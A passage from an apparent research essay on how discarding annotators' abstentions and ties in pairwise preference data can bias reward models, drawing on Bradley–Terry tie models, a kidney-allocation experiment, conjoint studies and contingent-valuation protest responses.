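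If Davidson's model were correct, counting a tie as half a win for each response, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, would be worse than deleting ties. The odds in the example would become 3.87 to 1.87, or about 2.1 to 1, which would reduce the gap from 1.10 to 0.73.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots and may declare a draw. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Rating systems normally move the two chatbots' ratings closer together after a draw. Ignoring draws instead improved predictions of later votes in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, with average relative gains between 0.5% and 3%. Ignoring the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. This suggests that many draws did not mean the two chatbots were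 equally good, but the results concern chatbots' overall ratings, not the reward of individual responses.

Luce's requirement can fail when one option is a close substitute for another. Rodríguez's statistics notes give the standard example. Half of commuters take the train and half take a bus. The bus passengers don't care about colour, so they split evenly between red and blue buses. The odds of taking the train rather than a red bus are therefore 2 to 1. If the blue buses stop running, their passengers will presumably move to the red ones, and the odds will become even.

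Abstaining can substitute for one of the responses in the same way. Suppose that on the mining pair from the previous section, 50 annotators pick A, which puts a price on the hill, 25 pick B, which does not, and 25 abstain in protest at the pricing. The protesters would all pick B if they had to choose, so the annotators are evenly split, but deleting the abstentions gives A odds of 2 to 1.

The softmax result therefore needs the random influences on each option's appeal to be independent, a condition also given in the manual for the statistics package Stata. For example, something that makes an annotator dislike response A on a particular day must not also make abstaining more attractive. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that human preferences between texts violate this assumption when a third text is available. There is little reason to expect the assumption to hold better when the third option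 is abstaining.

### When annotators abstain on close calls

Rao and Kupper published a different model of abstention in 1967, in which the annotator answers only when the difference between the responses seems large enough. On each comparison, the annotator perceives a difference equal to the true reward gap plus random noise. The annotator picks A if the perceived difference is above log θ, picks B if it is below −log θ, and abstains in between. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Rao and Kupper were thinking of judges whose senses cannot detect small differences.

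If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which is the one behind the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities have a simple form. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, gives them as

P(A) = α_A / (α_A + θα_B),

P(B) = α_B / (α_B + θα_A),

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)α_A α_B / [(α_A + θα_B)(α_B + θα_A)].

If A has strength 3, B has strength 1 and θ is 2, the annotator picks A with probability 3/5, picks B with probability 1/7 and abstains with probability 9/35, or about 26%. When the annotator does choose, the odds favor A by 3/5 to 1/7, or 4.2 to 1. Leaving out the abstentions therefore raises A's apparent support from 75% to 81% and the reward gap from 1.10 to 1.44.

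The error arises because the annotator's impressions in favour of B tend to be weak. If forced to choose, the annotator would follow even a small perceived difference and would pick A 75% of the time, which gives A odds of 3 to 1. When abstaining is allowed, 80% of the impressions that favour A are strong enough to produce an answer (60 out of 75), but only 57% of those that favour B are (14.3 out of 25). The ratio of these answer rates is 1.4, so leaving out abstentions raises the odds of A from 3 to 3 × 1.4 = 4.2.

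Under this model, deleting abstentions always widens the gap between two unequal responses but never reverses their order. It adds at most log θ to the gap, which is 0.69 in the example, and causes no error when the responses are equally strong. For close pairs, the gap grows by about the same percentage as the abstention rate. When θ is 2, a third of annotators abstain on an evenly matched pair, so deletion makes small gaps about a third too large.

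If every reward gap were a third too large, the developer could compensate by making the penalty for moving away from the original model a third stronger. The error matters more when annotators abstain more often on some subjects than on others. Suppose a 10% abstention rate on recipes makes small gaps there 10% too large, while a 40% rate on end-of-life care makes small gaps there 40% too large. No single penalty strength corrects both, so training will put extra weight on end-of-life care, where annotators were less sure.

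As this model predicts, removing the coin flips from the kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues made the majority look larger than it was. Language model developers also discard close calls deliberately. Chen and colleagues point out that, for Llama 3, Meta kept pairs in which one response was labelled better or significantly better and discarded pairs with similar responses. If those labels reflect the strength of the annotator's impression, discarding the similar pairs should exaggerate majorities in the same way.

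Making everyone choose may not recover the right gap either. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) assumes that annotators who see no clear difference pick at random when they can't declare a tie. In the example, the 26% who would have abstained then split evenly between A and B, which brings A's share to 73% and the odds to about 2.7 to 1. Deleting their abstentions gives odds of 4.2 to 1. Making them choose gives the correct 3 to 1 only if they follow their faint impressions instead of picking at random.

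A developer can't tell from data on a single pair whether Davidson's model or Rao and Kupper's is right. If 60% of annotators pick A, 14.3% pick B and 25.7% abstain, both models fit these percentages exactly. Rao and Kupper's model gives a ratio of A's strength to B's of 3 to 1, while Davidson's gives 4.2 to 1, so the developer would need to know which model applies before deciding whether deleting the abstentions did any harm.

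The difference is modest in some real data. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reports the choices of 303 students in Vienna who compared universities for a semester abroad and could state no preference. In one comparison, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Deleting the 26 gives a gap of 0.71, while applying Rao and Kupper's formula to all 303 gives 0.65. In another, 132 chose Barcelona, 104 chose Milan and 67 had no preference, and the same two methods give gaps of 0.24 and 0.20. The choice of model matters proportionally more in the second comparison because more students were undecided, as the rule for close pairs predicts.

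Having many pairs helps in principle to distinguish the models, because they predict slightly different changes in the abstention rate as the gap grows. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) fitted extended versions of both models to the judgments of 30 secretaries, who compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. Misfit was 49.8 for the threshold version and 48.2 for the extension of Davidson's model, where a value near 53 or below indicates a good fit. Both therefore fit well, and the data barely distinguished them.

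### When reluctant annotators hold different views

The softmax result applies to one annotator, or to several with the same weights. It can fail badly when the developer pools annotators who differ both in what they prefer and in how readily they answer.

Suppose 100 annotators see the mining pair. The 60 willing annotators always answer, and they split 42 to 18 for response A. The 40 reluctant annotators answer one time in four, and only 10% of them prefer A. Within each group, answering is independent of preference, so on average one of the four reluctant annotators who prefer A will answer, along with nine of the 36 who prefer B.

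| Group | Prefer A | Prefer B | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 willing | 42 | 18 | 42 | 18 |
| 40 reluctant | 4 | 36 | 1 | 9 |
| All 100 | 46 | 54 | 43 | 27 |

The developer sees 70 answers, of which 43 (61%) favour A, and estimates a reward gap of log(43/27), or +0.47. If everyone had answered, 46% would have favoured A and the gap would have been log(46/54), or −0.16, so leaving out the abstentions reverses its sign. In the formula at the start of the section, the response rates are 93% for people who prefer A (43 of 46) and 50% for those who prefer B (27 of 54).

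The bias in this example arises because the reluctant group makes up 40% of the annotators but gives only 14% of the answers, and it mostly prefers B. No annotator avoids the question because of the answer they would give. Each could follow the softmax model exactly, and a study of any one of them would show no problem with deleting abstentions.

With the penalty strength τ at 0.1, as in the earlier optimisation example, a gap of +0.47 makes the trained model favour A by about 100 to 1. The correct gap would make it favour B by about 5 to 1.

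The result would reverse even if the reluctant annotators answered much more often. If 75% of them answered, the data would contain 45 choices of A and 45 of B, a tie. If fewer answered, the majority would appear to favour A. At the tie, only 10 of the 100 annotators abstain, so an overall skip rate just above 10% is enough to reverse the result.

As with age in the earlier example, a developer who records each annotator's group can correct for this, but only if the ten reluctant annotators who answered resemble the thirty who didn't. Demographic data may also not identify the groups, since people of the same age, religion and nationality can feel differently about putting a price on a hill.

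The direction of the bias depends on the reluctant group's opinions. If 90% of them had preferred A, A's true support would have been 78%, and deleting abstentions would have lowered the estimate to 73%. If they had split 70 to 30 like the willing annotators, deletion would have caused no error at any answer rate. In real data, removing a group of annotators can change majorities, as it did when Ghafouri and colleagues excluded highly inconsistent ones.

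### When contested prompts lose most of their answers

Abstention can also depend on the prompt alone, for instance if annotators skip most questions about burial grounds and hardly any about office supplies. Then the answers on each prompt are a fair sample, but the dataset contains too few contested prompts.

Some evidence suggests that the prompt affects whether people reach a verdict. Tang and colleagues had a language model rate 3,000 Chatbot Arena prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the prompts rated least difficult and 35% more likely on those rated least subjective. But draws were hardly more common between chatbots with similar overall ratings, although the models of Davidson and of Rao and Kupper both predict more draws between evenly matched options. This is only weak evidence against those models, because two chatbots with equal overall ratings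 can still give responses of very different quality to a particular prompt.

Deleting draws from the arena data removes more of the easy and factual prompts than of the contested ones. Users who found a question offensive may also have left without voting. The data therefore support the idea that the prompt matters, but they don't show that people abstain most on contested subjects.

Losing contested prompts does no systematic harm if the reward model can learn a separate pattern for them. To see what happens if it can't, suppose that half the prompts are ordinary and half involve sacred goods. The two responses in each comparison differ only in that one recommends saving money. Saving money is worth +1 on ordinary prompts, so 73% of annotators choose that response. It is worth −1 on sacred-goods prompts, so only 27% choose it. Annotators answer 95% of the ordinary comparisons and 20% of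 the sacred-goods comparisons.

Now fit a reward model that assigns a single value to saving money, whatever the prompt. A least-squares average of the two true values, weighted by the number of answers, gives

(0.95 × 1 + 0.20 × (−1)) / (0.95 + 0.20) = 0.65.

If no annotator abstained, the weights would be equal and the average would be 0. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood instead of least squares gives +0.62, so the least-squares approximation is close.

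Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the Bradley–Terry model can't fit every comparison, training minimises its average error, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that when the reward gaps are small, this is approximately a weighted least-squares fit. A comparison that everyone skips has no weight, so the model can be wrong about it without increasing the training loss.

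The simple model would be inaccurate even if every annotator responded, because its value of 0 would be wrong by 1 on both kinds of prompt. Abstentions shift the value to +0.65, which reduces the error to 0.35 on ordinary prompts but increases it to 1.65 on prompts about sacred goods. The model then predicts that 66% of annotators will choose the money-saving response on sacred-goods prompts, when the true figure is 27%.

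The usual check on a reward model would not reveal this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging reward models partly by their accuracy on comparisons held back from training. In the example, the held-back comparisons would also lack most of the sacred-goods answers. A model that always predicts the money-saving response would be right on 65% of the answered comparisons, but only 50% of all the comparisons that annotators saw.

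A reward model based on a large language model is much more flexible than this. It may be able to learn that saving money counts in favour of a response about office supplies and against one about a burial ground. It would then recover both values correctly, and the abstentions would only reduce precision. With 20 answers for every 100 comparisons, the standard error on sacred-goods prompts is about 2.2 times what it would be if annotators answered every comparison. But the fewer examples a model has of one kind of prompt, the more it must rely on patterns from other prompts, and developers often limit training to prevent overfitting. Its rewards on rare kinds of contested prompt may therefore still mostly reflect what it learned from ordinary prompts.

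Discarding ties can change the mix of prompts considerably even when no person abstains. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used fixed rules to compare 3,600 pairs of responses to legal questions and discarded the ties, which left 1,220 pairs. If the supplied documents contained an answer, the rules could separate two responses on any of four criteria. If they did not, the only criterion was whether each response tried to answer, so two attempts always tied. Discarding ties under such rules can easily leave one type of question with far fewer pairs than another.

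Changes in the mix can also alter the ranking of responses to a single prompt. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. In one version, the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. The better response wins a majority in every pair, but no set of scores fits all three log-odds. With equal amounts of data for each pair, the best-fitting scores are 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which wrongly ranks B first.

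Suppose annotators skip so many comparisons of B with C that this pair gets only a fifth as many answers as each of the other pairs. The fitted scores become about 0.17 for A and 0.14 for B, so the abstentions happen to correct a ranking that would be wrong if annotators had answered every comparison.

The mix of comparisons can matter even more when annotators disagree. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which RLHF on pooled preferences favoured response B, the majority's choice, when the only alternative was R. When the data also included a third response, G, the trained model produced R almost every time. If annotators skipped every comparison involving G, the remaining data would again favour B.

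### Why the bias has no general direction

Different causes of abstention can affect the same pair in opposite directions and cancel out. In the earlier example, with strengths of 3 to 1 and a θ of 2, the annotators' answers give odds of 4.2 to 1. If annotators also withhold two out of every seven answers for A because they expect a reviewer to disapprove, the share picking A falls from 60% to 43%, the share picking B stays at 14%, and the odds return to exactly 3 to 1. Deleting the abstentions then gives the correct odds, even though about 43% of annotators abstain for reasons closely related to their preferences. If they withheld three out of seven, deletion would understate A's lead instead of exaggerating it.

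Experiments with an optional neutral answer also show mixed effects, although the clearest examples involve language models rather than people. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), models tested for social bias could reply "Prefer not to answer". When they chose an answer, it was usually close to the one they gave when forced, but the measured imbalance between social groups grew on some benchmarks and shrank on others. In simulated puzzle tasks in *RENEW* (2026), the differences between excluding ties and including them were small and inconsistent.

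A developer can't reliably predict the direction of the bias from the subject alone. On the mining pair, leaving out abstentions by people who hold the hill sacred would make the response that puts a price on it look too popular, while leaving out abstentions by people who privately favour the mine would make that response look less popular than it is. A developer can't tell from the answers alone which group is larger. In the example of the willing and reluctant annotators, the developer sees 43 choices of A, 27 of B and 30 abstentions. Of the 30 who abstained, 27 would have picked B, but the data would look the same if they had favoured A in the same proportion as the people who answered, in which case leaving them out would have been harmless.

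## Collecting abstentions and testing whether they are informative

Of the 100 annotators in the last example, 43 picked A, 27 picked B and 30 abstained, and these counts can't show whether deleting the abstentions does harm. Let s be the share of all 100 who would pick A in a forced choice, and let q_A and q_B be the answer rates of people who prefer A and people who prefer B. The counts then give

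s × q_A = 0.43 and (1 − s) × q_B = 0.27.

These are two equations with three unknowns, and any s between 0.43 and 0.73 solves them. Deleting the abstentions is harmless if s is 0.61 and reverses the majority if s is 0.46. Recruiting more annotators only makes the estimates of 0.43 and 0.27 more precise. Splitting the data by age or subject doesn't help either, since every subgroup adds two equations and three unknowns. A statistical model can supply the missing equation by assumption, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption.

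A developer can do better by keeping a usable record of abstentions, going back to some of the people who abstained and, if the budget allows, requiring a random group of annotators to answer everything.

### Recording what annotators declined

The cheapest step is to log every comparison an annotator sees, including those left unanswered. Storage costs almost nothing, and without the log the developer can't compute a response rate or identify who abstained. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026), ten freelance workers sorted 3,000 consumer complaints into six product categories, entering 0 if they were unsure and wanted to abstain. The researchers discarded the zeros when training their models but published them with the labels. Later that year, *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*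 (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) used the published zeros to study when people abstain.

A single abstention code doesn't record why the worker abstained, so a 0 could mean that the complaint fitted two categories, the text made no sense or the worker was tired. For preference data, a developer needs at least four buttons besides A and B.

| Button | What the annotator means | What the developer can do |
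|---|---|---|
| Equal | The responses are equally good | Treat it as an answer that puts the reward gap near zero |
| Cannot compare | Neither is better, and they are not equally good | Keep it apart from ties, since there may be no gap to estimate |
| Will not compare | I object to ranking these two | Look for a hidden preference, which may be strong |
| Do not know | I lack the knowledge to judge | Supply the facts, or ask someone better informed |

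Annotators won't always use the buttons as intended, and "equal" and "cannot compare" are especially easy to mix up. The developer can check a sample of these answers by correcting a minor error in response A and asking the annotator to compare the pair again. An annotator who was indifferent should now pick A.

Faulty items need a separate code. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, annotators marked each example as annoying, legitimate, "unsure" or "garbled". "Garbled" meant that text extraction had left the example unreadable, and the researchers excluded these examples from their rates. If "unsure" and "garbled" had shared a code, extraction errors would have looked like indecision.

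Extra buttons take longer to explain and leave fewer abstentions under each code. They also give people who could have answered a way to avoid doing so. *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments*, a survey of people who work in health care, notes that participants may opt out to save effort or avoid a difficult choice. Annotators should at least earn the same whether they answer or abstain, because otherwise the log will partly reflect the difference in pay.

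Asking for a short reason helps to separate abstentions that have different causes. One annotator may click "will not compare" because response A puts a price on the hill, and another because the decision belongs to the community. But if only abstentions require a reason, abstaining takes more work than choosing, and some people will pick a response to avoid the extra question. The developer can instead ask for a reason after a random quarter of all clicks, so that choosing and abstaining take the same effort on average. The reasons are still self-reported, and some will be rationalisations.

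The log should also record which annotator responded, when, and how far into the session. In the complaints data, workers' response rates ranged from about 75% to 97%, which a pooled figure would hide. Timing helps identify fatigue, since tired annotators should skip more towards the end of a shift whatever the subject. If every annotator sees the comparisons in a different random order, the developer can separate the effect of a question's late position from the effect of its difficulty. The main risk is to privacy, because a list of the questions someone refused to answer about assisted dying or religion is sensitive. A random identifier is enough for the analysis. Totakura and colleagues recorded nothing about their workers' identities, yet other researchers could still analyse each worker separately.

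### Asking the same people again

Asking again shows whether an abstention persists. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, distinguish persistent abstention from non-persistent abstention, in which a researcher can repeat the query until the person answers. On the mining pair, an annotator who skipped from fatigue will probably answer the next morning, while one who objects to putting a price on the hill will probably refuse again. Asking again therefore recovers answers mostly from annotators whose reason for abstaining was temporary, and the developer can't assume that these answers represent everyone who abstained.

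The developer should also re-ask some comparisons that people did answer, because answers change too. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They varied which patient appeared on the left and the order of the patients' features. On controversial questions, an average of 10% to 18% of a person's answers differed from that person's usual choice, compared with 1% or less on the three uncontroversial questions in the larger study, which had 82 participants. The averages and spreads for the controversial questions in that study imply that two answers by the same person would disagree about a fifth of the time. So if an abstaining annotator picks B when re-asked, the developer needs to know how stable people's answers to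 that question are.

If 10,000 comparisons produce 800 abstentions, re-asking a random half of the abstentions and a random 5% of the 9,200 answers takes 860 more judgments, or 8.6% more work. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that checking a whole dataset for consistency is expensive, but they treat this as a problem of efficient design and think even a small set of repeated items can be useful. They also found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistently they rated harm. This suggests that developers can't avoid the expense by screening annotators for these traits instead.

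### Assigning the format at random

The strongest test randomly assigns annotators to one of two formats. Both groups see the same comparisons, but one must choose A or B while the other may also abstain. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in what they prefer and how readily they would abstain. The forced group's share for A then estimates s, which supplies the third equation. If those in the optional group who chose favour A by the same margin as the forced group, deleting the abstentions leaves the forced-choice gap unchanged. If the margins differ by more than chance would explain, whether people abstain is related to what they would pick.

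The two groups also indicate how the people who abstained would have voted. Let p_F be A's share in the forced group, p_O its share among the answers in the optional group, and a the abstention rate. If having the option changes nobody's choice except by letting them abstain, the forced share is a weighted average of the share among those who would answer and the share m among those who would abstain. Rearranging gives

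m = [p_F − (1 − a) × p_O] / a.

Randomising annotators is better than randomising individual comparisons, because being able to abstain on one question may affect how someone approaches the next. The developer can still train on the forced group's labels. But the test needs a lot of data when few people abstain. Suppose 70% of those who answer favour A, and those who abstain would split evenly if forced to choose. With a 30% abstention rate, the two formats differ by 6 percentage points, and a test with an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level needs about 960 answers in each format. With a 10% abstention rate, the difference is 2 points and the test needs about 8,400. These figures assume that answers are independent, so tests with repeated answers from the same people need more.

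Forcing people to choose also raises an ethical problem, because some will find the choice offensive. They must be free to leave, and the developer must record who leaves and at which question. If people who hold the hill sacred drop out of the forced group, the remaining answers no longer represent what everyone would pick, and random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable.

### The kidney experiment in full

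McElfresh and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their kidney experiment, the first of their two studies. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed everyone the same 15 pairs of patients in the same order. They told participants that a patient who didn't get the kidney would probably die within a year. The votes add up to 62 people in the group that could flip a coin and 60 in the group that had to choose a patient, although the paper's appendix gives 60 and 59.

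The researchers called the patient with more votes on each question the majority patient, and this was the same patient in both groups on all 15 questions. The coin-flip group voted for the majority patient 581 times and the minority patient 74 times, and abstained by choosing the coin flip 275 times (30%). The last column converts each split into a reward gap.

| How the votes are counted | Majority | Minority | Majority share | Gap |
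|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip group, flips discarded | 581 | 74 | 88.7% | 2.06 |
| Forced group | 751 | 149 | 83.4% | 1.62 |
| Coin-flip group, each flip split into half-votes | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% | 1.22 |

McElfresh and colleagues tested whether discarding the coin flips, or counting each as half a vote for each option, would reproduce the forced group's split. They rejected both hypotheses at the 1% level.

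If the coin-flip group had the same preferences as the forced group, 83.4% of its 930 responses, or 776, would favour majority patients. People cast 581 votes for majority patients, so the remaining 195 would have to come from the 275 coin flips (71%), and the other 80 flips would favour minority patients. On this assumption, people who favoured the majority patient voted 75% of the time (581 of 776), and those who favoured the minority patient voted 48% of the time (74 of 154). The ratio of these rates is 1.56, and its logarithm, 0.44, is the difference between the first two gaps in the table.

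If every answer were independent, the margin of error on the 71% would be about 10 points either way. The estimate also assumes that the two groups were alike to begin with, but the paper states only that participants "were divided into two groups", not that the division was random. It further assumes that people who would choose anyway make the same choices whether or not they are offered a coin flip. If being forced lowered the majority share among those people by 2 points, the implied share among coin-flippers would rise from 71% to about 76%. If only 10% had abstained, the same 2-point shift would change the estimate by 18 points.

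The significance test pools up to 15 answers from each person as if different people had given them. Recomputing it from the counts gives a chi-squared statistic of about 8.5 for the first hypothesis. If two answers from the same person had a correlation of just 0.1, the statistic would fall to about 4 and the p-value would rise to nearly 0.05. The evidence that discarding coin flips changes the result is therefore weaker than reported. It would be safer to calculate one share per person, or to repeatedly resample people with all their answers instead of single answers.

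Pooling the questions could also mislead, since coin flips change each question's weight in the pooled result. This seems to matter little here. In the published votes for each question, the majority share was higher in the coin-flip group than in the forced group on 13 of the 15 questions, and the average difference within a question was 5.0 points, close to the pooled difference of 5.3.

But the questions behind the pooled 71% differed widely. Judging by the forced group's votes, only about a third of the 26 people who flipped the coin on the first question would have picked the majority patient, compared with nearly all of the 35 who flipped it on the tenth. With about 60 people in each group, these estimates are rough. Still, the tenth question and the thirteenth, which had the most coin flips, were the only two on which discarding the flips made the majority look smaller. McElfresh and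 colleagues describe a similar pattern for patients who differed only in having three or four drinks a week. People overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most flipped the coin when they were allowed to. A developer who pooled questions of both kinds might find no overall difference and wrongly conclude that discarding the flips was safe for each question.

### Evidence from choice experiments

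Political scientists face a similar problem in conjoint experiments, where respondents choose between profiles, such as two candidates or two news stories, whose features vary at random. These experiments usually estimate an average marginal component effect, which is the change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one feature changes, averaged over the other features. In *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments*, Miller and Ziegler (2024) show that letting respondents abstain can change the size of this effect and even its sign. The change depends on how many respondents would rather abstain than pick a profile without their preferred feature, and on how those respondents rank the remaining profiles.

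An invented example shows how the sign can change. Suppose 45 of 100 readers want political news, while 55 want only sport but dislike politics more than business. If they must all choose between a political story and a business story, business wins by 55 to 45. If they may abstain, the 55 sports fans do so and politics wins by 45 to 0. Both results are accurate, the first as a measure of how people rank the two stories and the second as a measure of what they would read.

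Miller and Ziegler (2022) replicated two conjoint experiments to show that leaving out a realistic abstention option could change the estimates. In their replication of a 2016 experiment on news stories, they required a random subset of respondents to pick one of two stories and let the others pick one or abstain. A developer could run the same test on annotators.

Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, asked 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes to choose between lifestyle programmes that differed in features such as cost and expected weight loss. Each patient answered nine questions with the option of joining neither programme and the same nine without it. Patients were willing to pay about €44 a year for a general exercise schedule instead of a flexible one when they had to choose a programme, but €19 when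 they could opt out. Two other estimates were higher with the opt-out, rising from €114 to €134 for individual consultations and from €77 to €98 for losing 10 more kilograms, though neither change was statistically significant. The features ranked in the same order of importance in both formats.

Veldwijk and colleagues also report that the percentages moving from each programme to the opt-out differed by more than 5 points on 13 of the 18 questions. They take this as evidence against Luce's requirement that the odds between two options not depend on a third. If these are percentages of all respondents, the evidence is weak. For example, if one programme leads by 70% to 30% and half of each side opts out, the programmes lose 35 and 15 points, but the odds between them do not change.

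A patient who declines a lifestyle programme also differs from an annotator who declines to compare, because the patient may prefer staying out to joining. Although 22% of patients chose to stay out every time, excluding them made no notable difference to the results.

*Measuring Absolute and Relative Levels of Policy Support using Conjoint Choice Experiments* (Smith and Kolcava, 2024) is a case study of carbon taxes in the United States. It found that relative support for the policies was similar whichever way the researchers asked, while the absolute level varied substantially with the method and with whether people could abstain. This is somewhat reassuring for reward models, which learn only relative scores. But choosing between policies that differ in their details may not provoke the kind of refusal that pricing a burial ground would.

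### Choosing first and opting out afterwards

In the Dutch study, patients opted out less often if they had answered the forced questions first. Veldwijk and colleagues think that practice made the choices easier, and suggest a dual-response design, in which people make a forced choice and then immediately say whether they would have opted out. *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, a review, strongly recommends this design, and the health-app survey used it.

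The design records each annotator's choice and a response indicator, which is whether they would have answered if allowed to abstain. Suppose 46 annotators pick A and 54 pick B, and then 3 of those who picked A and 27 of those who picked B say they would rather have abstained. The answer rates are 93% for A and 50% for B, so the developer has found the bias without needing a separate group of annotators.

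However, the second question has to be about the comparison itself. The health-app survey asked participants whether they would recommend the assessment they had just picked or none, which measures whether the better option is good enough. An annotator might find both responses unacceptable and still rank them easily. People may also be less willing to say they would have abstained once they have committed to an answer, and the design still forces a choice on those who object to choosing.

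### Comparing response rates with difficulty

A developer who has already collected the data can still check whether people abstain more on some items than on others. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan did this with 2,999 of the consumer complaints. They measured difficulty by the predictive entropy of a classifier that had not seen these complaints in training. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the categories. The annotators answered 97.2% of the time on the easiest tenth of complaints and 82.7% on the hardest tenth.

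These were category labels rather than preferences. Each complaint had a benchmark category, and choosing one raised no moral objections, so an abstention probably meant that the annotator didn't know the answer. Even in this kind of work, people don't always abstain more often on harder items. Totakura and colleagues also had workers sort film plots into genres. The workers were right on only 56% of the plots, compared with 79% of the complaints, but they abstained on just 3% of the plots, compared with 8% of the complaints, so apparently many of them guessed.

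Response rates that fall with difficulty don't show that answers are missing not at random, and neither do skip rates that differ by topic. On a hard item, people who would have given different answers may still abstain equally often. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan assume this in their model, where the chance of a response may depend on the text of a complaint but not on its unknown category once the text is known.

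Their abstentions are informative in a different sense. If people abstain more when the classifier's probabilities are close to even, each abstention is evidence of where the boundaries between categories lie, just as a tie in Davidson's model is evidence of the size of the reward gap. Ignoring abstentions wastes this information but needn't bias the result. The researchers tested methods for choosing which complaints to send to an annotator, keeping the real pattern of abstentions but replacing each answer with the benchmark category. With 600 complaints queried beyond an initial 300, the method that learned from abstentions had a test error of 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for a method that only allowed for the chance of getting no answer. The difference was small but statistically significant. It doesn't show whether people who abstained would have answered differently from the rest.

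Response rates are therefore most useful for deciding where to spend money on the randomised test. Deleting abstentions could do the most harm on subjects where many people abstain, so the developer can test those subjects first.

### What a forced answer measures

All the stronger tests use forced answers as the standard of comparison, but a difference between formats has more than one explanation. The implied 71% in the kidney experiment could mean that the coin-flippers had hidden preferences and favoured the majority patient less strongly than other people did. The same figure would also result if 54% of the coin flips came from people with the same preferences as those who chose, and 46% came from people with no preference. When forced to choose, the first group would have picked the majority patient 88.7% of the time and the second would have picked at random. In that case, 88.7% is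 the correct figure for people who have a preference, so discarding the coin flips gives the right answer and forcing people to choose understates it.

Repeating questions might separate these accounts where adding participants would not, because people who pick at random should change their answer about half the time. Boerstler and colleagues found that answers were less stable on questions that participants considered more difficult, which suggests that forced answers are least reliable on the comparisons where people most want to abstain. Accidental clicks don't explain the changes, because participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice before moving on, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

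Even stable forced answers may not reflect people's values. In the example of patients who differ by one drink a week, participants who had to choose agreed almost completely. Yet most participants who could flip a coin did so, apparently because they didn't think one drink should decide who lives. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that forcing a choice may bias the results against people who drink more than average. A reward model trained on the forced answers would learn a large gap between the two patients, because near-unanimous choices imply a strong preference under the Bradley–Terry model. In this case, the coin flips may be a better guide to people's values than the forced answers.

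## Evidence from people who refuse to price public goods

Clean rivers and wild eagles have no market price, so economists who want to know what they are worth to the public often ask people directly, a method called contingent valuation. A survey describes a change, such as cleaning up a river, and a way of paying for it, such as a tax or a donation, then asks what the respondent would pay. Some surveys let people name any sum or circle one on a list. Others ask for a yes or no to a single amount, which varies between respondents. Economists then estimate the average willingness to pay from how quickly support falls as the amount rises.

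Some people refuse to put a price on public goods. Economists have argued for decades about whether to exclude them from the analysis, and have measured how much this choice affects the results. Developers face the same choice when annotators skip comparisons.

### Telling a protest from a true zero

When a survey asks how much people would donate to protect a river, some offer nothing because they don't care about the river or can't afford to donate. Economists call this a true zero. In a protest response, a person answers zero or refuses to answer because they reject the question, and they may value the river highly.

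Researchers usually separate protests from genuine zero bids by asking people why they bid zero. *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation* (Halstead, Luloff and Stevens, 1992) reports a survey that asked New England households about donating to a private fund to keep bald eagles, wild turkeys or coyotes in the region, or to control coyotes. People who said no could answer that the amount was too high, that the animal was worth nothing to them, that the money should come from taxes and licence fees, or that the animal mattered but they refused to put a dollar value on it. They could also write in another reason. Of the 305 respondents, 207 bid zero, and the researchers classed 98 of these bids as protests because the respondents chose the answer about taxes or the one about refusing a dollar value.

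*Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation* (Frey and Pirscher, 2019) cites an analysis of 157 studies in which protests averaged 18% of responses and reached 59%. But researchers disagree about what counts as a protest. *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies* (Rankin and Robinson, 2018) reviews 38 valuation studies and finds that most treat "I can't afford it" as a true zero, while one treats it as a protest. One study counts difficulty in answering as a true zero, and others count it as a protest. A study of adding folic acid to flour even counted zeros from people who opposed such additives on principle as true zeros.

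The usual procedure also misses people who object but still offer to pay. Frey and Pirscher asked 1,335 people in Germany how much more they would pay for eggs and meat if farmers treated the animals better, and asked nearly all of them for their reasons, whatever they bid. About 9% bid zero and gave a protest reason. Counting everyone who gave a protest reason raised the figure to 32%.

### Dropping protests or counting them as zero

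Researchers usually drop protest responses, count them as genuine bids of zero, or estimate what the protesters would have paid. Dropping them is the most common. *Valuing an urban marathon as a public sport service*, a study of the Seoul marathon, removed 180 of 1,250 responses as protests, which raised the share of people willing to pay from 66% to 77%.

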